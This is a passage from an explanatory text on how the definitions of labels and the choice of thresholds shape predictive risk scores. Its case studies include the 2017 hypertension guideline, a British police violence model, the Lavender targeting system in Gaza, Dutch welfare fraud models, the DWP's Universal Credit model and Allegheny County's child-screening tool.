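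The real increase in serious fraud accounts for 375 of the 8,980 extra flags, about 4%, and the lower threshold for about two-thirds. These shares depend somewhat on the order of the steps. If the office had lowered the threshold before anything else changed, that step would have added 5,050 flags instead of 6,140. A minister who saw only the totals might wrongly announce that fraud had more than doubled.

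The office can measure the threshold's effect by applying last year's threshold to this year's scores. The effect of the new definition is harder to see. A second office that kept its old definition, but where serious fraud actually rose to 3,500 cases, would also catch 2,800 people and wrongly flag 5,790 if its error rates were the same. The two offices would have the same precision, miss rate and false positive rate, and no other measure calculated from these counts could distinguish them.

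The test labels follow the new definition too, so a flagged careless error counts as a success in the first office's records. If that office still catches 80% of serious frauds, only 1,200 of its 8,590 flags (14%) meet the old definition, compared with 33% in the second office. To find this out, someone has to rejudge the cases by the old definition.

### The blood pressure line

In November 2017, a new guideline from the American College of Cardiology and the American Heart Association changed the definition of hypertension, or high blood pressure, and with it the label for tens of millions of Americans. A blood pressure reading has two numbers, the pressure when the heart beats and the pressure between beats. Until then, a US adult had hypertension if the first number was at least 140 or the second at least 90. The guideline lowered those thresholds to 130 and 80.

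*Potential US Population Impact of the 2017 ACC/AHA High Blood Pressure Guideline* (Muntner, Carey and colleagues, 2018) applied both definitions to the same blood pressure readings from a national survey. The new definition raised the share of adults with hypertension from 31.9% to 45.6%, or about 31 million more people. The share for whom the guidelines recommended drugs rose much less, from 34.3% to 36.2%. For most of the newly diagnosed, the new guideline advised changes in diet and exercise, and it reserved drugs for those who already had heart disease or were at high risk of it.

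The main new evidence was the SPRINT trial, published in 2015. It randomly assigned 9,361 people aged 50 or over, all at raised risk of heart disease, to treatment aimed at bringing systolic blood pressure (the first number in a reading) below either 120 or 140. After about three years, 5.2% of the group with the lower target had suffered a heart attack, a stroke, heart failure or a similar event, or had died of one, compared with 6.8% of the other group. Deaths from all causes were also lower, at 3.3% against 4.5%. Fainting, very low blood pressure and kidney injury were more common with the lower target. Long-term studies of large populations also showed that risk rises steadily from well below 140, so that threshold had no special biological meaning.

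The American Academy of Family Physicians declined to endorse the guideline. It thought the panel had given SPRINT too much weight compared with other trials, and it objected that the panel's chairman had also chaired the trial's steering committee. SPRINT had excluded people with diabetes and tested how far to lower the blood pressure of people at high risk, so it didn't show that a healthy 40-year-old with a reading of 132/78 gains anything from a diagnosis. The trial's staff also took readings with automatic devices after five minutes of rest, which tends to give lower numbers, so a patient who measures 130 at a hurried clinic appointment might have measured less in the trial.

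The diagnosis itself may do some harm. A 1978 study of Canadian steelworkers found that they took more sick leave after learning that they had high blood pressure. However, later trials in China found that lower blood pressure targets led to fewer heart attacks and strokes, including among people with diabetes. The American societies kept the 130/80 threshold when they revised their guideline in 2025, while European cardiologists still define hypertension as starting at 140/90. Someone with a reading of 134/82 therefore has hypertension under the American guideline but "elevated blood pressure" under the European one.

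Suppose a clinic's 1,000 patients resemble the country as a whole, and its model perfectly predicts which of them have hypertension under the old definition. It flags 319 people. Under the new definition 456 patients have hypertension, so the model misses 137 of them, or 30%. If the developer retrains it on diagnoses made under the new definition, it can be perfect again, but it will be predicting a different label.

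Anyone who reads the guideline can follow the change, because the societies published the old threshold, the new one and its date. This also let Muntner and colleagues count the same people under both thresholds.

### A police model for "most serious violence"

The National Data Analytics Solution was a British project, funded by the Home Office and led by West Midlands Police, to build predictive models for several police forces. One model scored people already known to the police on how likely they were to commit their first offence of "most serious violence" with a gun or a knife within 24 months. According to the project's *Ethics Committee Briefing Note* (2019), a positive case was someone police had charged with such an offence who had not committed one before.

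The project reported that of the 100 people at highest risk, 54 in the West Midlands or 74 in West Yorkshire would go on to commit such an offence. Superintendent Nick Dale presented the model to West Midlands Police's independent ethics committee in November 2019. According to the committee's *Minutes and Advice* (2019), he used a base rate of 0.05%, as roughly 1,300 of the about 2.4 million people in the data committed a first offence of this kind. Police could work with perhaps 100 to 150 people, so the developers set the cutoff to produce a list of that size.

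Nearly all the committee members thought 54% was very low, but Dale thought it offered an unprecedented chance to intervene before anyone was hurt. Both had a point, since 46 of the 100 people would be false positives, yet 54% is about 1,000 times the base rate. If the list came from all 2.4 million people, the model had wrongly flagged about one in 52,000 of those who would not offend. That is a quarter of the best false positive rate in the SKYNET slides, and low enough to deserve some suspicion.

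In March 2020 the National Data Analytics Solution (2020) told the committee about "a coding error" in the definition of the training dataset. The team had found the error while preparing the model for live use and checking how a new data structure would affect its features. The team also reported that it was not feasible, with the data available, to identify people before their first gun or knife offence "with any degree of precision".

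Earlier checks had missed the error. An outside reviewer had examined the problem definition, method and results, and recommended trying other algorithms. A forensic psychologist had been asked whether the predictors made clinical sense. The developers had also planned to validate the model on later data not used to train it. This test would have repeated the mistake if the same code defined the positives in both the training and test data, but the project's updates to the committee don't explain what the code did wrong.

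#### Five new definitions

One committee member called the error a "stark reminder" of the risk to young people, and another asked why the team was exploring new definitions before it had worked out why the first one failed (West Midlands Police Ethics Committee, 2020). The team replied that it wanted to change the model so that it supported existing decisions.

In July the National Data Analytics Solution (2020) withdrew the figures of 54 and 74, saying the true precision was "significantly lower", and presented five possible definitions. These differed on whether the offence had to be the person's first, whether it had to involve a weapon, and whether the weapon had to be a gun or a knife. Precision was highest without any of the three conditions, so the team chose that definition.

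This is what we would expect from the arithmetic. The project put the new base rate at 1.9% of about 400,000 people, or 7,600 positives, which is about 35 times the old base rate. Both the population and the definition had changed. If the original 1,300 positives were all among the 400,000, the smaller population alone would have raised the base rate sixfold, to 0.33%, and the wider definition would have raised it almost sixfold again. With a base rate of 1.9%, even a precision of 54% would be only 28 times better than picking people at random.

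The project acknowledged as a drawback that many of the people at the top of the new list had already had a lot of contact with the police, who had often tried to prevent them from being violent. The new definition replaced an outcome that would have been useful to predict, but couldn't be predicted from the data, with an easier one that officers may already have been able to predict.

The team therefore suggested combining the model with lists that police drew up themselves. The team reconstructed how Project Guardian, the force's knife-crime operation, would have chosen 65 people from historical data. The model rated 29 of them as at elevated risk.

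| | People | Later committed most serious violence | Did so with a knife |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone Guardian would have chosen | 65 | 24 (37%) | 8 (12%) |
| Also rated as elevated risk by the model | 29 | 13 (45%) | 6 (21%) |
| Not rated as elevated risk | 36 | 11 (31%) | 2 (6%) |

The model seems to improve prediction somewhat, but with so few people the difference between 45% and 31% could easily be chance, and the project called the results preliminary. An operation that dropped the other 36 people would also have missed 11 of the 24 who became violent. The table also shows that, under a knife-crime team's narrower definition of the label, about four in five of the people on the combined list were false positives.

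The West Midlands Police Ethics Committee unanimously advised rejecting the model. Its *Minutes and Advice* (2020) say the committee still didn't know how the model improved on existing decisions, why its accuracy was good enough, or what would protect young people from harmful interventions. A later paper from the National Data Analytics Solution (2022) lists the work on most serious violence as paused.

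### Lavender

The police project reported its error and its new definitions to a committee, which published the papers. Much less is certain about Lavender, which the Israeli military has used in Gaza. Most of the public account comes from six Israeli intelligence officers who spoke anonymously to the journalist Yuval Abraham. Abraham (2024) shared their testimony with the Guardian before publishing it in *‘Lavender’*, an article for +972 Magazine and its Hebrew partner, Local Call. The military denies the central claims, and no outsider has examined the system.

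According to the officers, Lavender used mass surveillance data on most of Gaza's 2.3 million residents to give almost every person a score from 1 to 100 for how likely they were to be a militant. It was trained on the records of known members of the military wings of Hamas and a smaller group, Palestinian Islamic Jihad. After Hamas led the attack of October 7, 2023, which killed about 1,200 people in Israel, the Israeli military used Lavender to find low-ranking members it had not tracked before the war.

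#### Who counted as an operative

The officers described several changes that lengthened the list, including a change of policy. In earlier wars, they said, the military had attacked people in their homes only if they were senior commanders, a few dozen names that officers researched one by one. After October 7 it treated every member of Hamas's military wing as a target, whatever their rank.

The meaning of "operative" also varied. Hamas ran Gaza's government, so it employed police officers and rescue workers as well as fighters. A source who had worked with the team that trained Lavender said that the team used the term "loosely" and included civil defence workers in the training data. As with the phone numbers that the NSA added to its courier data, some of the added positive examples may not have been people the system was meant to find. The source worried more about what the model would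 learn from these workers than about the workers themselves. Someone who coordinates ambulances may call many of the same people as a civil defence worker does, so a model trained to count the civil defence worker as an operative is more likely to flag the ambulance coordinator.

A senior officer whom Abraham calls B. said the definition was sometimes broader, and that the machine then flagged civil defence workers and police officers who "don't really endanger soldiers". The Guardian's *‘The machine did it coldly’* (2024) quotes the same officer as saying the number of targets depended on "where you set the bar of what a Hamas operative is". At its peak, the system produced 37,000 names.

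That phrase could describe the label or the threshold, and the officers' testimony suggests that both changed. B. also said that on days without enough targets "we attacked at a lower threshold", because commanders kept demanding more. A broader definition and a lower threshold both lengthen the list, but they add different people. A broader definition adds police officers whom the model correctly identifies as Hamas employees, while a lower threshold adds people whom the model classifies with less confidence, whatever the definition.

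The war may also have affected the features and the base rate. A book by a commander of Unit 8200, the intelligence unit that developed Lavender, describes a similar "target machine" without naming Lavender, and gives frequent changes of phone or address as examples of suspicious features. If Lavender used such features, they would have become much less informative once bombing forced people from their homes and, as one source said, people in Gaza were changing phones "all the time". And if the military attacked the people with the highest scores first, true operatives would have become rarer among those who remained. The military would then have had to lower the threshold to keep producing the same number of targets per day, even if the definition had never changed.

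#### What was the 10% measured against?

The officers said that about two weeks into the war, intelligence staff checked a random sample of several hundred of Lavender's targets by hand. They found that 90% were correct, and the military then approved the system for sweeping use. This figure is a precision, so it doesn't measure how many militants the system missed. If it applied to all 37,000 names, about 3,700 would be wrong.

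A random sample is a sound way to estimate precision, and several hundred names are enough for a rough answer. With 300 names and 30 errors, chance alone would leave a range of about 7% to 14%. The definition that the checkers used matters much more. Abraham reports that the sample tested "affiliation with Hamas", and elsewhere that 10% of the targets were not members of its military wing at all. These are different standards. Suppose that of 300 people in the sample, 216 belonged to the military wing, 54 worked for the Hamas police or civil defence, and 30 had no connection with Hamas. The error rate is 10% if affiliation is enough and 28% if only fighters count. (The split is invented. Nobody has published the real one.)

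Estimates of the number of militants raise the same difficulty. According to the Guardian, Israeli and American estimates before the war put Hamas's military wing at about 25,000 to 30,000 people. If there were 30,000 and only they counted as militants, at least 7,000 of the 37,000 names on Lavender's list (19%) were wrong. But Lavender also looked for members of Islamic Jihad. In August 2025, +972 Magazine's *Israeli army database suggests at least 83% of Gaza dead were civilians* described a military intelligence database that listed 47,653 people as active in the two groups' armed wings. By that count, all 37,000 names could have been right. The magazine's sources said the database drew on captured internal documents, which the journalists couldn't verify. It may also include people who joined after Lavender's list was at its longest.

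It's also unclear whether the checkers had independent evidence, such as an informer or a membership roll, or only the phone records and contact lists that the model used.

The check was also done early. Suppose the list held 20,000 names, 10% of them wrong, and a lower threshold later added 17,000 more, 30% of them wrong. The error rate for the whole list would be about 19%, while officers still quoted 10%. The officers didn't tell Abraham whether anyone repeated the check after the threshold or the definition changed.

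The 10% also does not cover everything that could go wrong between a flag and a strike. B. said the most common mistake occurred when a Hamas member had given his phone to a son, an older brother or a stranger, and the military then bombed that person at home. A checker who confirmed that the phone's registered owner belonged to Hamas would have marked such a case as correct. The figure does not count the other people in the building either. Two officers said that in the first weeks they were allowed to kill up to 15 or 20 civilians in a strike on one low-ranking militant, so most of the people killed in such strikes could be civilians even if every name on the list was right.

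#### The twenty-second check

The officers said that for low-ranking targets they had to check only that the person was a man, since the armed wings have no women. B. spent about 20 seconds on each target and thought he added nothing "apart from being a stamp of approval". This check could reveal that a militant's wife was using his phone, but not that his brother was.

Not every source was critical. One argued that in wartime officers should focus only on senior commanders, and that the army had to accept the margin of error for everyone else. B. trusted a statistical system more than a soldier who had lost a friend two days earlier. That is a serious argument if the alternative is a grieving soldier's hunch. But the Guardian's sources said that in earlier wars officers had discussed each target and a legal adviser had approved it.

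#### The military's account

The Israel Defense Forces (IDF) reject this description. They told the Guardian in writing that they use no AI that identifies militants or "tries to predict whether a person is a terrorist". They said Lavender is a database for cross-referencing intelligence sources, not a list of confirmed operatives whom soldiers may attack. They also denied any policy of killing tens of thousands of people in their homes.

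A longer statement from the IDF (2024), last updated in October 2026, sets out the procedure. A trained intelligence analyst must identify each target, and an authorised intelligence officer must approve it. An operational commander who did not help identify the target then assesses the expected military advantage and the harm to civilians in that case, and decides whether to strike. An entry in Lavender cannot be the sole basis for identifying anyone as a target. The military says that staff regularly update the database and verify its data, and that such tools reduce errors by giving analysts quicker access to relevant intelligence.

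The statement also defines a lawful target as someone the analyst identifies as a member of an organised armed group, such as Hamas's military wing, or someone who takes a direct part in hostilities. A civil defence worker doesn't meet this definition merely by working for the Hamas government. The IDF told the Guardian that its legal policy on this point did not change during the war. If both accounts are accurate, the label used in the software came to differ from the written rule, which stayed the same.

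The accounts are partly compatible in other ways too. The IDF mostly describes what its directives require, while the officers describe what they say happened in target rooms during the first weeks. What happens in practice can differ from the directives, because soldiers can break rules under pressure or commanders can relax them. Opinio Juris' *Expedient or Reckless?* (2024) notes that the IDF doesn't appear to deny using digital technology to produce targets on a large scale.

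But the two sides contradict each other on whether software scored people. Abraham cites a 2023 lecture in which the head of Unit 8200's data science and AI centre described a system that found "dangerous people" by their similarity to known militants. He said that his team ranked the results and set a threshold, and that people made the final decision. He was discussing a 2021 operation and, as far as Abraham reports, did not name Lavender. The lecture makes it harder to believe that the military had never tried to predict who was a militant, but it doesn't prove that Lavender worked this way in 2023.

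#### What remains unverified

The officers' testimony is detailed, and Abraham says all six had first-hand experience of using AI to find targets. But they are anonymous, they spoke to the same journalist, and they don't agree on everything. One said the mass bombing of low-ranking militants stopped after the first week or two, mainly to save bombs. Others said the sweeping approval came about two weeks into the war, and that the list grew to tens of thousands some weeks later. How many people the military attacked because of a Lavender score is unknown.

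*The Israel Defense Forces' Use of AI in Gaza*, from the British defence research institute RUSI, concludes that outsiders can't fully assess the claims unless the IDF opens its systems. But it finds that the evidence points to more concern with speed than with accuracy. Human Rights Watch (2024) examined four digital tools the Israeli military uses in Gaza and found that they rely on faulty data and inexact approximations.

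The intelligence database reported in 2025 is the most important numerical evidence to emerge since. In May of that year it listed about 8,900 operatives as dead, 7,330 of them with certainty. +972 Magazine compared this with the overall death toll and concluded that at least 83% of the dead were civilians. The military told the Guardian that the figures were incorrect, but didn't say which ones. Even if they are right, they are evidence about how Israel fought the war. They can't be used to calculate an error rate for Lavender, because they cover every kind of attack over 19 months and most of the civilians who died had presumably never been flagged.

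In *Civilian harm is pre-programmed into the system* (2026), the German site netzpolitik.org interviewed Taylor Kate Woodcock and Rainer Rehak about an analysis which found that Lavender violates international humanitarian law. In *Israel's leaders vowed to wipe out Gaza. AI made it possible* (2026), Ben Daniel argues that AI made mass bombardment look like thousands of separate decisions, each of them legally defensible. An error rate of 10% could help create that impression, because it sounds like a risk that was measured and accepted. Outsiders can't judge whether it was, because the military hasn't published the several hundred names in the sample, the definition that the checkers applied to them, or the threshold in force that day.

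## What have audits of welfare and child-protection scores found?

Welfare and child-protection offices have disclosed much more about their models than the Israeli military has about Lavender, sometimes by accident. The Dutch city of Rotterdam gave reporters the code and the finished model that its welfare office had used to look for fraud. It refused to release the training data, citing privacy, but the data was in the source code of a file of charts it sent instead. Lighthouse Reports, a newsroom that worked on the story with the magazine WIRED, published its analysis in 2023.

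From 2017 to 2021, Rotterdam scored its welfare recipients, about 30,000 people, between 0 and 1 with a model it had built with the consulting firm Accenture. The model's 315 inputs included age, gender, language skills and caseworkers' comments on people's appearance. Some of the people flagged only had to show bank statements or proof of address. Others had their homes visited by investigators, who reportedly went through the laundry and counted toothbrushes.

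### How Rotterdam turned investigations into labels

The training data covered roughly 12,700 people the city had investigated. Each had the label "yes fraud" or "no fraud", depending on whether the investigation had found a breach of the rules. Unintentional breaches also counted as fraud, so someone who misread a letter and reported a change too late could get the same label as someone who hid a second income.

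Counting honest mistakes as fraud changes who gets high scores. Suppose 5% of people cheat, however well they read Dutch, and another 10% of good readers and 25% of poor readers make honest mistakes. The recorded "fraud" rates are then 15% and 30%. A model that predicted this label perfectly would give poor readers twice the score of good readers on average, although both groups cheat at the same rate.

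The city had a reason to count mistakes. Recipients must report changes in their finances or living situation, and Rotterdam told the reporters that it wanted to find unreported changes quickly because the outcome gets more unpleasant for the person the longer this takes. The label is reasonable for that purpose, and a letter or phone call would be a natural response to a flag, but the label is a poor guide to whose belongings to search.

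The people in the training data also differed from welfare recipients in general. The city had picked some of them at random, but it had investigated others because of anonymous tips or as part of "theme" investigations of a whole group, such as young men in one neighbourhood. It retrained the model every year, partly on people the model had flagged. About half of the training cases had a positive label, but the city found a breach in only 21% of its random investigations.

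A model trained on such data gives scores that are too high to read as probabilities. If the positives and negatives in the data otherwise resemble those in the population, a simple formula corrects the odds:

true odds = odds implied by the score × (0.21 / 0.79) / (0.50 / 0.50)

A score of 0.50 then means a risk of 21%, and a score of 0.70 means 38%. Because the correction is the same for everyone, this error alone doesn't change who is at the top of the list. But the order changes if the city selected different groups in different ways. Suppose 20% of men and 20% of women break a rule. The city investigates 100 women after tips, which are often right, and finds 60 breaches. It also checks 100 men in a theme investigation and finds 20. A model trained on these cases rates women as three times as risky as men. Lighthouse Reports warns of this kind of error but couldn't tell which groups it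 had affected in Rotterdam.

The data included only 52 people under 27. This group makes up about 7% of recipients, so a representative dataset of the same size would have included about 880. Age was still the most important input, with almost three times the influence of the next one, and younger people got higher scores. The scores for people in their early twenties were based on a few dozen cases or on a pattern extrapolated from older people.

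### A weak ranking and a fixed cutoff

Rotterdam set its cutoff by quota, referring the 10% of recipients with the highest scores for investigation. But the city selected only about 1,000 people a year, or about 3% of its 30,000 recipients. Either it scored only part of its caseload or its staff didn't investigate everyone in the top 10%.

The city's own evaluation found the model 50% more accurate than picking people at random. If this refers to the share of selected people who had broken a rule, the model raised that share from 21% to about 32%. At those rates, staff would find about 315 breaches in 1,000 investigations instead of 210, and about 685 people would be investigated without a breach being found. Nobody has published what share of the breaches were deliberate.

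Margaret Mitchell, an AI ethicist who reviewed the model's performance curve for the reporters, called it "essentially random guessing". That is only slightly too harsh. If the model flagged a tenth of recipients, it would catch 15% of those who had broken a rule and wrongly flag 9% of the others, while random selection would flag 10% of each group. The 105 more breaches it would find than random selection might justify a cheap check of documents, but they are a weak basis for choosing whose home to enter.

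### Whom the Rotterdam model flagged

The reporters first compared how often real people in each group in the training data scored above the cutoff. Then they made two copies of the data that differed in only one characteristic (for example, everyone was a woman in one copy and a man in the other) and scored both. The second test separates the effect of that characteristic on the score from the effects of other characteristics that tend to go with it.

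The two tests can give quite different results. Parents were 1.7 times as common above the cutoff as in the data as a whole. But when the reporters changed only parenthood, people with one child were over-represented by just 9%, so most of the gap came from other characteristics, such as having been in a relationship. Women were 1.25 times as likely as men to be flagged. Language had the largest effects. About 20 inputs recorded some aspect of it, and when the reporters changed the ones for Dutch proficiency together, people with poor Dutch were 2.2 times as likely to be flagged as people with good Dutch.

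Small effects added up when one person had several of these characteristics. The model was more than five times as likely to flag a migrant mother with money problems as a single Dutch man with the opposite characteristics. Some inputs were also of doubtful quality. Many people had "0" as their language code, and the city admitted it didn't know what this meant. Those people were over-represented among the people flagged.

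These results show whom the model suspected, but not whether it was wrong about them more often. The reporters would have needed the labels to check that, and the city withheld them. A group can have higher scores because its members break more rules, because past investigators looked harder at them, or because they make more honest mistakes. Even the training labels couldn't have been used to tell these explanations apart, since they came from the same investigations. A random sample with outcomes by group would have been much more useful, and Rotterdam had carried out random investigations.

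The city's code included a test for whether groups such as women or young people were over-represented among those flagged, but Rotterdam confirmed that it never used the test. Other internal checks later found bias, and the city changed the inputs four times before it suspended the model in 2021. The model had been out of use for well over a year by the time of the 2023 reporting, so the reporting did not force the city to stop, contrary to some later accounts.

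### Amsterdam tries to do better

Amsterdam knew about such failures when it began to design its own system, Smart Check, in 2019. Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam’s High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025) reproduces an investigation by MIT Technology Review, Lighthouse Reports and the newspaper Trouw. The city gave them several versions of the model and data on how it had scored real applicants.

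Smart Check scored new welfare applications instead of people already receiving welfare. Caseworkers were sending suspicious applications to investigators, who found no wrongdoing in more than half of them. The city hoped that a model could send investigators fewer applications and find more of those with major errors. It estimated that this would save €2.4 million a year and keep up to 125 people out of debt collection. The Max Planck Society's *Automatically disadvantaged?* reports that flagged applications were marked "research-worthy". This describes a flag more accurately than "fraud" would.

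The model used 15 inputs, such as the applicant's assets and earlier benefit claims. The developers left out gender, nationality, age and postal codes, and chose a type of model that lets staff see how each input affects the score. The label differed less from Rotterdam's. It came from 3,400 past investigations, so the model still learned from people someone had already found suspicious. The label counted only major errors, which excluded trivial slips, but an honest applicant can make a major error.

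Amsterdam defined fairness as applicants from different groups being equally likely to face a needless investigation. The first version failed this test in May 2022. It was nearly twice as likely to wrongly flag applicants with a non-Western nationality as those with a Western one, even though nationality wasn't an input. It was also 14% more likely to wrongly flag men than women. The city ran the same test on its caseworkers, which few agencies do, and found that they were more likely to wrongly flag women and Dutch nationals.

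#### Reweighting the data

The developers then made past cases with errors count less in training if the applicant was non-Western and more if the applicant was Western. Suppose the data contain 100 people from each group, and investigators found errors in 60 of the non-Western cases and 40 of the Western ones. If each of the 60 counts as two-thirds of a case, they add up to 40, equal to the number of non-Western cases without errors. If each of the 40 counts as one and a half cases, they add up to 60, equal to the number of Western cases without errors. Both groups then have a weighted error rate of 50%, so the training data give the model no basis for treating signs of a foreign background as signs of error.

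This is the right correction if the original difference came from biased investigations. If the difference was real, perhaps because the forms are harder for people who grew up elsewhere, the correction hides it. The weights are the same in either case. Hans de Zwart, a digital rights advocate who advised the city, raised another objection, that equal treatment of migrants and non-migrants overall doesn't guarantee equal treatment of migrant women, or of migrant women in a particular part of the city.

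The reweighted model wrongly flagged Dutch and non-Dutch applicants at equal rates on the old cases. It was also 20% more accurate than caseworkers in internal tests. The city piloted it in 2023 despite objections from its Participation Council, a committee of benefit recipients and advocates. The council considered the system disproportionate because only about 3% of applications were fraudulent.

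#### The pilot

Smart Check scored almost 1,600 real applications while caseworkers reviewed the same ones. It flagged more applications than the city had intended and was no better than the caseworkers at finding those that deserved a closer look. Its bias had also reversed, and it now wrongly flagged women and Dutch nationals more often, as the caseworkers did. The reporters found that it was also more likely to wrongly flag applicants with children, a bias the city had not tested for.

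The published account doesn't explain the reversal. It probably happened partly because the developers had balanced the errors among people already under investigation, while the pilot scored ordinary applicants, and false positive rates depend on who is scored. Chance may also have contributed, since with 1,600 applications the number of people wrongly flagged in each group may have been small.

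In November 2023 Rutger Groot Wassink, the official in charge of social affairs, ended the pilot. The project had cost about €500,000, plus €35,000 for the consulting firm Deloitte. Its manager, Paul de Koning, had wanted another 12 months to refine the model, and the results don't rule out that this would have worked. But the pilot served its purpose. A test on old cases had suggested that the model was fair and outperformed staff, and the test on new applications contradicted both findings before the city had come to depend on the model.

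### Universal Credit in the UK

Britain's Department for Work and Pensions (DWP) has released much less. One of its models flags possible fraud in requests for advances on Universal Credit, the main working-age benefit. The Guardian reported in December 2024 that an internal fairness analysis had found a "statistically significant outcome disparity", with the model wrongly selecting people more often in some age, disability, marital-status and nationality groups than in others. The department withheld which groups fared worse, and the analysis didn't cover race or sex. The department had said the system raised no immediate concerns about discrimination, partly because a person made the final decision.

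In October 2026 an MP, Ben Spencer, asked how many claims AI had referred for investigation each year since 2023, how many of those referrals proved correct, and how the results differed between groups. The department replied that it doesn't use AI "to refer claims directly for fraud investigation" and gave none of the figures (*Social Security Benefits*, UK Parliament, 2026).

Four weeks later, IBTimes UK's *DWP Tests AI To Select Universal Credit Reviews* (2026) described a live test of a model that picks Universal Credit claims for review. The two statements are consistent if a review is not a fraud investigation. In its answer, the department describes these reviews as checks on claims "at risk of being incorrect", a broader category than fraud that, like Rotterdam's, can include honest mistakes. The department also puts benefit fraud at 2.2%, but this can't be used as the model's base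 rate, because the model is used to find incorrect claims and the fraud figure measures money, not the number of claimants.

The department says staff will make all decisions in the test. This protects people from losing money because of a score alone, but the model still influences who has to go through a review. Without the results by group that Spencer asked for, claimants can't tell whether that burden falls evenly.

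### Allegheny County's label is its own decision

The Allegheny Family Screening Tool predicts whether a child will be removed from home. Removal usually follows an investigation by the agency that uses the score, so a flag can help produce the outcome that makes it count as correct, as with Chicago's list. If nobody investigates a child in equal danger, dismissing the report may look correct.

The county limits this effect by hiding the score from investigators. But a family that nobody visits is still less likely to lose a child, whatever is happening in the home.

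The label also differs from what screeners are trying to judge. *AI Mismatches* (2025) notes that the model predicts a long-term outcome, while screeners focus on whether a child is safe now. The paper contrasts the tool with Hello Baby, another county model that identifies families with newborns who might benefit from extra help. A wrong flag from Hello Baby results in an unnecessary offer of services, while one from the screening tool can lead to an investigation and, at worst, contribute to separating a family.

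#### What a score of 18 means

The developers divided the children in their test data into 20 equal groups by predicted risk, so a score of 20 means that a child's risk is in the top 5%. Fewer than half of the children who scored 20 were later removed. Risk rises unevenly with the score. *Better Together?* (Grimon and Mills, 2025) describes a similar tool used in Colorado, where a score of 1 means a risk below 0.5%, a 15 means 14% and a 20 means 48%.

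About 15% of children score from 18 to 20, but the tool flags whole households, based on the highest score of any child. *The Devil is in the Details*, a 2023 ACLU audit by Marissa Gerchick and colleagues, gives the example of a call about a five-year-old who scores 5 and has a 15-year-old sibling who scores 18. The sibling's score puts the whole household under the high-risk protocol. Gerchick and colleagues calculated that this rule would label 33% of Black households and 20% of other households high risk. The number of children doesn't explain the gap, since Black households also had higher scores than other households of the same size.

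The developers had mostly reported how well the tool predicted removal for individual children. When the auditors measured it by household, as the county uses it, its accuracy was sometimes lower and the racial gaps larger.

The county has also changed its thresholds while using the tool. In November 2018 it introduced a low-risk default, which recommended dismissal for households with scores below 10 in which every child was over 11. In October 2019 it extended the default to scores of up to 12 and children as young as seven. A family with a score of 11 whose youngest child was nine would have gone from no recommendation to a recommended dismissal, with no change in its circumstances.

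#### Records that never expire

Some inputs record whether anyone in the household has ever been in the county jail, on juvenile probation or eligible for certain public benefits. A parent can't remove such a record. In 27% of reports about Black households, at least one person had a juvenile probation record, compared with 9% of reports about other households.

The auditors retrained the model without the juvenile probation data. Its AUC, the ranking measure the developers had tried to maximise, fell only from 0.739 to 0.737, but the share of families with a juvenile probation record who were labelled high risk fell by more than 10%. As in the hospital study, the large effect on who was flagged was not visible in the model's overall performance.

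Records of mental health or addiction treatment could add up to three points to a score. The records came from public services, so parents who paid for private treatment probably had none. The audit examined a 2021 version of the tool that the county had replaced by the time the audit appeared, but the auditors believed that several of the same design choices remained. The county did not answer their two requests for comment before publication.

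#### The county's case, and a family's

In the Associated Press' *Here's how an AI tool may flag parents with disabilities*, the county defended its use of disability data by saying that children with disabilities are more likely to suffer abuse or neglect, and that parents with disabilities may need more support. Traci LaLiberte, an expert on disability and child welfare, replied that there is no evidence that parents with disabilities harm their children more often. These claims are compatible, because the county's first point is about children, and its second is that parents may need help, which doesn't mean they are dangerous. But a model trained on removals can't distinguish a dangerous parent from one who needed help but had a child removed instead.

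Lauren and Andrew Hackney, who both have disabilities, took their baby to hospital because she had stopped drinking from her bottles. Officials accused them of neglect and placed her in foster care. She was still there more than a year later, when doctors diagnosed her with a disorder that can disrupt the sense of taste. The county won't disclose whether the tool scored the family, and a severely dehydrated baby might well have led to an investigation without it. Whether or not the tool scored the family, the girl would count as a positive case in any data used to train or test a later model, even if removing her was a mistake.

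In 2023 the Associated Press reported that the US Justice Department was investigating whether the tool discriminated against people with disabilities or other protected groups. The developers, Rhema Vaithianathan and Emily Putnam-Hornstein, said that caseworkers commonly consider the same factors without a tool. They have called it a moral imperative to use all the available data to protect children.

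Erin Dalton, the director of the Allegheny County Department of Human Services, argues that staff shouldn't have to make 14,000 to 16,000 such decisions a year with very imperfect information, according to NCJA's *Child Welfare and AI Debate Mirrors Criminal System's Struggle*. In its *Response to Ethical Analysis* (2019), the department also agreed with two ethicists that it would be wrong not to use the most accurate measure of risk. This is a strong argument if the tool predicts serious harm better than staff do, but when the county made it, it could show greater accuracy only in predicting removal. As of October 2026, the department still describes the tool as part of its screening process.

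### When the scores were wrong

The fault in Allegheny displayed wrong scores because some database queries had returned zeros in place of a family's real history. This let researchers test whether staff would notice. In *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020) recalculated the scores and compared them with those the screeners had seen.

Among families with a displayed score of 11 to 15, screeners sent an investigator to almost 60% of those whose correct score was higher than the one displayed, and to about 30% of the rest. The screeners seem to have had good reasons, since more than half of the investigated families whose displayed score was too low went on to receive services, compared with 15% of the other investigated families.

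Staff were less successful at resisting scores that were too high. They investigated 66% of the families whom the tool displayed as high risk, and 57% of those who would not have been high risk with the correct score. The investigation rate for all reports was about 45% both before and after the tool was introduced. Some of these families may have had correct scores just below 18, so not every investigation was necessarily a mistake. But staff needed a supervisor's approval to dismiss a high-risk report, which may have discouraged some justified overrides.

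A "wrong" score here is one that differs from what the model should have calculated, so the study doesn't show whether screeners can spot a correctly calculated score that misstates a child's risk. The screeners also had advantages that staff elsewhere may lack. They could hear the allegation and look up the records that the tool had processed incorrectly, and many had learned the job before the tool existed. De-Arteaga and colleagues ask whether new staff who have always had a score would do as well.

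### Did scores improve on unaided staff?

Rotterdam's model did better than random selection, but that doesn't show it did better than an experienced caseworker. Amsterdam made the more useful comparison, with caseworkers, and found no improvement. In both cities the measure of success was what investigators found.

Allegheny's results are more encouraging. Screeners investigated about the same share of reports after the county introduced the tool, but 44% of investigated families received new or continuing services, up from 37%. *Impact Evaluation of a Predictive Risk Modeling Tool* (Goldhaber-Fiebert and Prince, 2019) also found that accuracy improved, which *Using algorithms in child welfare* (Child Welfare Monitor, 2023) describes as a moderate improvement. The evaluation counted an investigation as accurate if it led to further action or if someone reported the child again within 60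 days, and a dismissal as accurate if nobody reported the child again within two months. Repeat reports are as weak a measure of serious abuse in this evaluation as they were in the model's original label.

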